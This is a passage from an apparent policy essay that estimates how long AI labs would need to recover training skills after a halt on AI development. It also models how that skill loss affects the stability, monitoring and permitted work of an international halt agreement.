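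The factory studies offer a rough check on the one-year figure. Benkard's estimates for Lockheed's airliner imply that a one-year break raises labour by 36% to 62%. If a lab that had stayed in practice needed 12 months to prepare and train a new model, the same percentages would add 4.3 to 7.4 months. This is consistent with the one-year figure but only weak support for it, since extra labour is not the same as extra time. The factory formula gives an implausible result for the dispersed team, because after a five-year break it implies 56 months of work, more than twice the 24 that the lab needed when it knew nothing.

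### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes the original assumptions and gives the resulting delay in months.

| Change | Together for one year | Dispersed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| The first build took 12 months | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| The first build took 32 months | 6.4 | 23.0 |
| AI systems halve the losses in workers, methods and tooling | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| Records, code and data all survive in working order | 3.4 | 11.0 |
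| Records, code and data survive, and AI systems halve the loss in workers | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Records, code and data are all gone | 13.0 | 20.6 |

In the table, AI systems reduce the losses in workers, methods and tooling because they are already good at following recorded recipes and repairing software. They don't reduce the loss of supervisors, because they are weaker at choosing what to do next. Even with their help and a perfect archive, the dispersed team loses almost ten months. If the lab had relied on agents before the halt and could no longer run them, the one-year loss in workers might be 50% instead of 10%, and the delay would rise from 4.8 months to 6.7.

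The table doesn't account for distillation from the old model's retained weights, which would restore its abilities quickly, though the engineers would learn less.

In the table, a team that stays together but loses its archive needs 13.0 months, while a dispersed team with a perfect archive needs only 11.0. This result is suspect. It follows from equal weights, which make records and tools count for as much as people. If workers and supervisors each count for 35% and the other parts for 10% each, the order reverses, to 7.7 months for the team without an archive and 13.3 for the dispersed one. Yi Tay's experience at Reka favours the second set of weights, because he left Google's software behind and still helped to train a strong model within about a year. Nobody has measured the right weights, though, so a lab can't use the estimate to decide whether to spend its money on salaries or on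 archives.

### The case for a fast rebuild

People who have trained a model once find it much easier to train another like it. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people using the system it built for GPT-4.5. If that is right, much of what the original team had to work out is now built into software, which a lab would keep in its archive.

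The remark is also relevant to how many engineers a lab could lose and still be able to retrain an old model. If 100 of its engineers could help and the job needs only ten, the lab could lose 90, provided that the remaining ten had the right mix of skills. However, OpenAI had been training models continuously since GPT-4, so its engineers were in practice and their software was up to date. The comparison is also about the number of people, so it is little evidence of how many months they would need.

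Other labs' recipes would also help. Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3 depends on public designs and software, which would still exist after a halt.

Better methods and chips would make the old target cheaper to reach. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third each year, while chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Over two years, these gains together would cut the cost of matching an old model by a factor of about 16. A single change can also save a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold for the same performance.

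Cheaper training also makes some of the lost know-how unnecessary. A run on a tenth as many chips has about a tenth as many hardware failures per day, so the lab may never need the tricks it used on its largest cluster. A lab that stopped alone would get all these benefits, but after a general halt it would get fewer, because other labs would not have been improving their methods. If chips kept improving at 1.35 times a year, that alone would still cut the cost of training to less than a quarter over five years.

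### The case for a slow one

A lab rarely wants only its old model back, and a larger model brings problems that the old recipe does not cover. The web page *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware as GPT-4. The company needed more computing power than any one of its clusters had, so it had to spread the run over several. Its engineers had to change how the run kept track of its state, even though they were experienced and had never stopped work.

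Weights & Biases describes a rare bug that the same project hit in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding numbers. The bug produced wrong results without any error message and took a great deal of debugging to find. No recipe would mention such an ordinary operation, so a returning team might copy every published setting correctly and still lose weeks to a fault like that. The team might also repeat Microsoft AI's mistake with repetitive STEM data, since the company has not named the sources.

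AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple pictures of what happens after a pause. In one, a lab resumes its old rate of progress, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind permanently. In the other, it jumps to where it would have been without the pause, because chips have improved in the meantime. The essay puts the truth somewhere in between, partly because a run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A lab that returned to far more chips than it had ever used would have to choose between working up through the intermediate sizes, which takes time, and jumping straight to the largest, which would make a failed run more likely.

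A shortage of experienced people could limit every lab at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It also quotes David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who put the number of people he would trust with a giant amount of computing at "sub-150". If five labs restarted together and each wanted 30 such people, they would need all 150. If 60 had retired or moved on for good, the remaining 90 would be enough for three labs, and the other two would have to train their own. Luan's number is one executive's impression and depends on how much he expects of a leader. Someone who had helped to run a large model under supervision might do nearly as well after a few months.

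A delay of a few months is plausible if a lab repeats an old model on familiar chips with some of its old staff. If the staff have been dispersed for five years and the lab is training a larger model on new chips, a delay of a year or more seems more likely. But after such a long halt, the lab would probably also need to replace its old chips, and it could do some of the relearning while it waited for the new ones.

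### What forgetting does to a halt agreement

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it closes the gap in two ways. Its own research advances at speed a, and it also picks up a share δ of the remaining gap G each month from ideas that spread from the leader. When a is constant, it catches a halted leader after

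T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Closing the six-month lead takes 12 months, because the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. In the constant-speed version, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.132. Doubling the follower's research speed halves u and cuts the time from 12 months to about 8.

The catch-up time also shrinks during the pause itself. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country has advanced in the meantime.

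Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country gains from it. Gan values cooperation at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If inspectors make an average of m findings a month, the chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m × w must be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring at rate m reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of a finding. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and the two countries can no longer agree on a pause that both would keep.

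Gan stresses that the values are illustrative, and halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's main example, a leader that waited for the scheduled end of the pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan's model has no term for lost know-how. A simple way to add one is to let F be the months that the follower needs for relearning and L the months that the leader needs. The follower's secret programme then takes F months longer to catch up, but the leader takes L months longer to restart once it learns of the cheating. If the leader can otherwise restart at once, the agreement needs

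catch-up time + F − L ≥ 6.89

If both countries need five months of relearning, the two terms cancel and the agreement still fails at month 18.9. In this model, forgetting delays that failure only if the cheater has forgotten more than the country that has to respond. In Gan's own results, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

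That conclusion assumes that other countries respond by racing the cheater. Scher and colleagues propose that countries respond to a violation with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the project. Neither measure requires anyone to train a model, so L no longer matters, and each month the cheater spends relearning gives the others another month to act. Widespread forgetting would therefore help an agreement that stops cheaters more than one that relies on the threat that other countries will resume training too.

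The extra months also count only if inspectors could notice the relearning. A country that got its engineers back in practice through permitted small runs before starting its secret programme would reduce F without alerting inspectors.

### When one side forgets more

A difference in forgetting can damage the agreement whichever side forgets more. If the leader forgets more, it can't respond in time when the follower cheats. If the follower forgets more, the leader risks less by cheating. Gan sets the time the follower has to answer a leader's breakout at 12 months throughout. With the new terms, this becomes 12 + L − F and must also stay above 6.89. The table combines the two conditions.

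| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time without forgetting | Values of F − L that keep the agreement workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | −5.1 to 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | −3.4 to 5.1 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | −1.7 to 5.1 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | −0.2 to 5.1 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.2 to 5.1 months |

Suppose that after a year the leader has lost 4.8 months, as in the worked estimate, while the follower has secretly kept its team in practice and lost nothing. F − L is then −4.8, far outside the range. If instead the follower has lost 4.8 months and the leader nothing, the agreement just holds. By month 24, it holds only if the follower has lost at least 1.2 months more than the leader.

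Neither government could measure how much skill the other had lost. Satellites and inspectors can find a data centre, but they can't show how well a rival's engineers would handle a loss spike. Each government might fear that the other was keeping a skilled team together under the label of permitted work, and keep one itself as insurance. Even if both had lost the same amount of skill, that suspicion could lead them to assume they had less time to respond than they did.

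Forgetting also affects how a country should leave an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. This calculation leaves out the time the members' teams would need to recover their skills. If they needed 4.8 months and could begin only when the notice ended, they would be ready 8.8 months after notice was given. The outsider's data centre might by then have been running for almost five months. Letting the teams practise during the notice period would remove most of that gap. Finke also points out that developers may prepare in advance if an agreement has a fixed end date, which would shorten the rebuild.

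### Work that a halt would allow

How much the engineers forget depends on what the agreement lets them do. Scher and colleagues propose to ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The proposal would also ban further training of more than 10²³ operations on existing models.

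A common estimate of a training run's size is six operations per active parameter per token. By that measure, some of the runs companies have described would be above the limits and others below them.

| Run | Approximate operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model on Microsoft AI's scaling ladder, with 100 tokens per parameter | 8 × 10¹⁹ | No permission needed |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
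| Largest model on Microsoft AI's ladder, with 100 tokens per parameter | 8 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Main pre-training of Microsoft AI's final model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Engineers could therefore keep up much of the craft within the size limits, including repairing software, watching live runs and deciding when to rewind them. A team that repeated the SmolLM3 training run every few months would stay in far better practice than one that trained nothing.

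A team under the ban would get much less practice with thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week, so 10,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. At Llama 3's failure rate, engineers would see about five unexpected interruptions in that time. A yearly drill of this size would test start-up and recovery, but it would not reveal problems like the dataloader fault that slowed SmolLM3 or the data that stopped helping halfway through a long run. Inspectors might not allow the drill, because the proposal lets them limit the connections between chips so that the machines can run models but not train them.

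The proposal would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. For prohibited research, the ban covers funding, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues want this because better methods would otherwise let a small, hidden cluster train models that once required a large one. As a side effect, the ban would stop senior researchers from passing on their judgement about new methods. Teaching approved methods might remain legal, so the next generation could learn to run an old recipe without learning how researchers developed it.

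Governments would also interview former researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Well-paid civilian work would make it harder for a secret project to recruit AI researchers. But a government that employed a whole team together would preserve the group that could restart training fastest.

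Safety research has the same double effect. Testing existing models would keep evaluators in practice, and running those models would give infrastructure engineers real clusters to maintain, but neither would exercise pre-training skills. Small reinforcement learning experiments would come closer, since they involve the same scoring rules and ways for a model to cheat as large ones. In Gan's model, if both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 25.5 because cooperation becomes safer. Gan assumes that this research does not improve either country's ability to train stronger models.

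Exceptions could matter more than the general limit. The body in charge of Scher and colleagues' agreement could allow runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine. If most of those permits went to one country, its engineers would stay in practice on large runs while the other country's would not. Dividing the permits equally would reduce that imbalance but also keep both countries closer to being able to restart.
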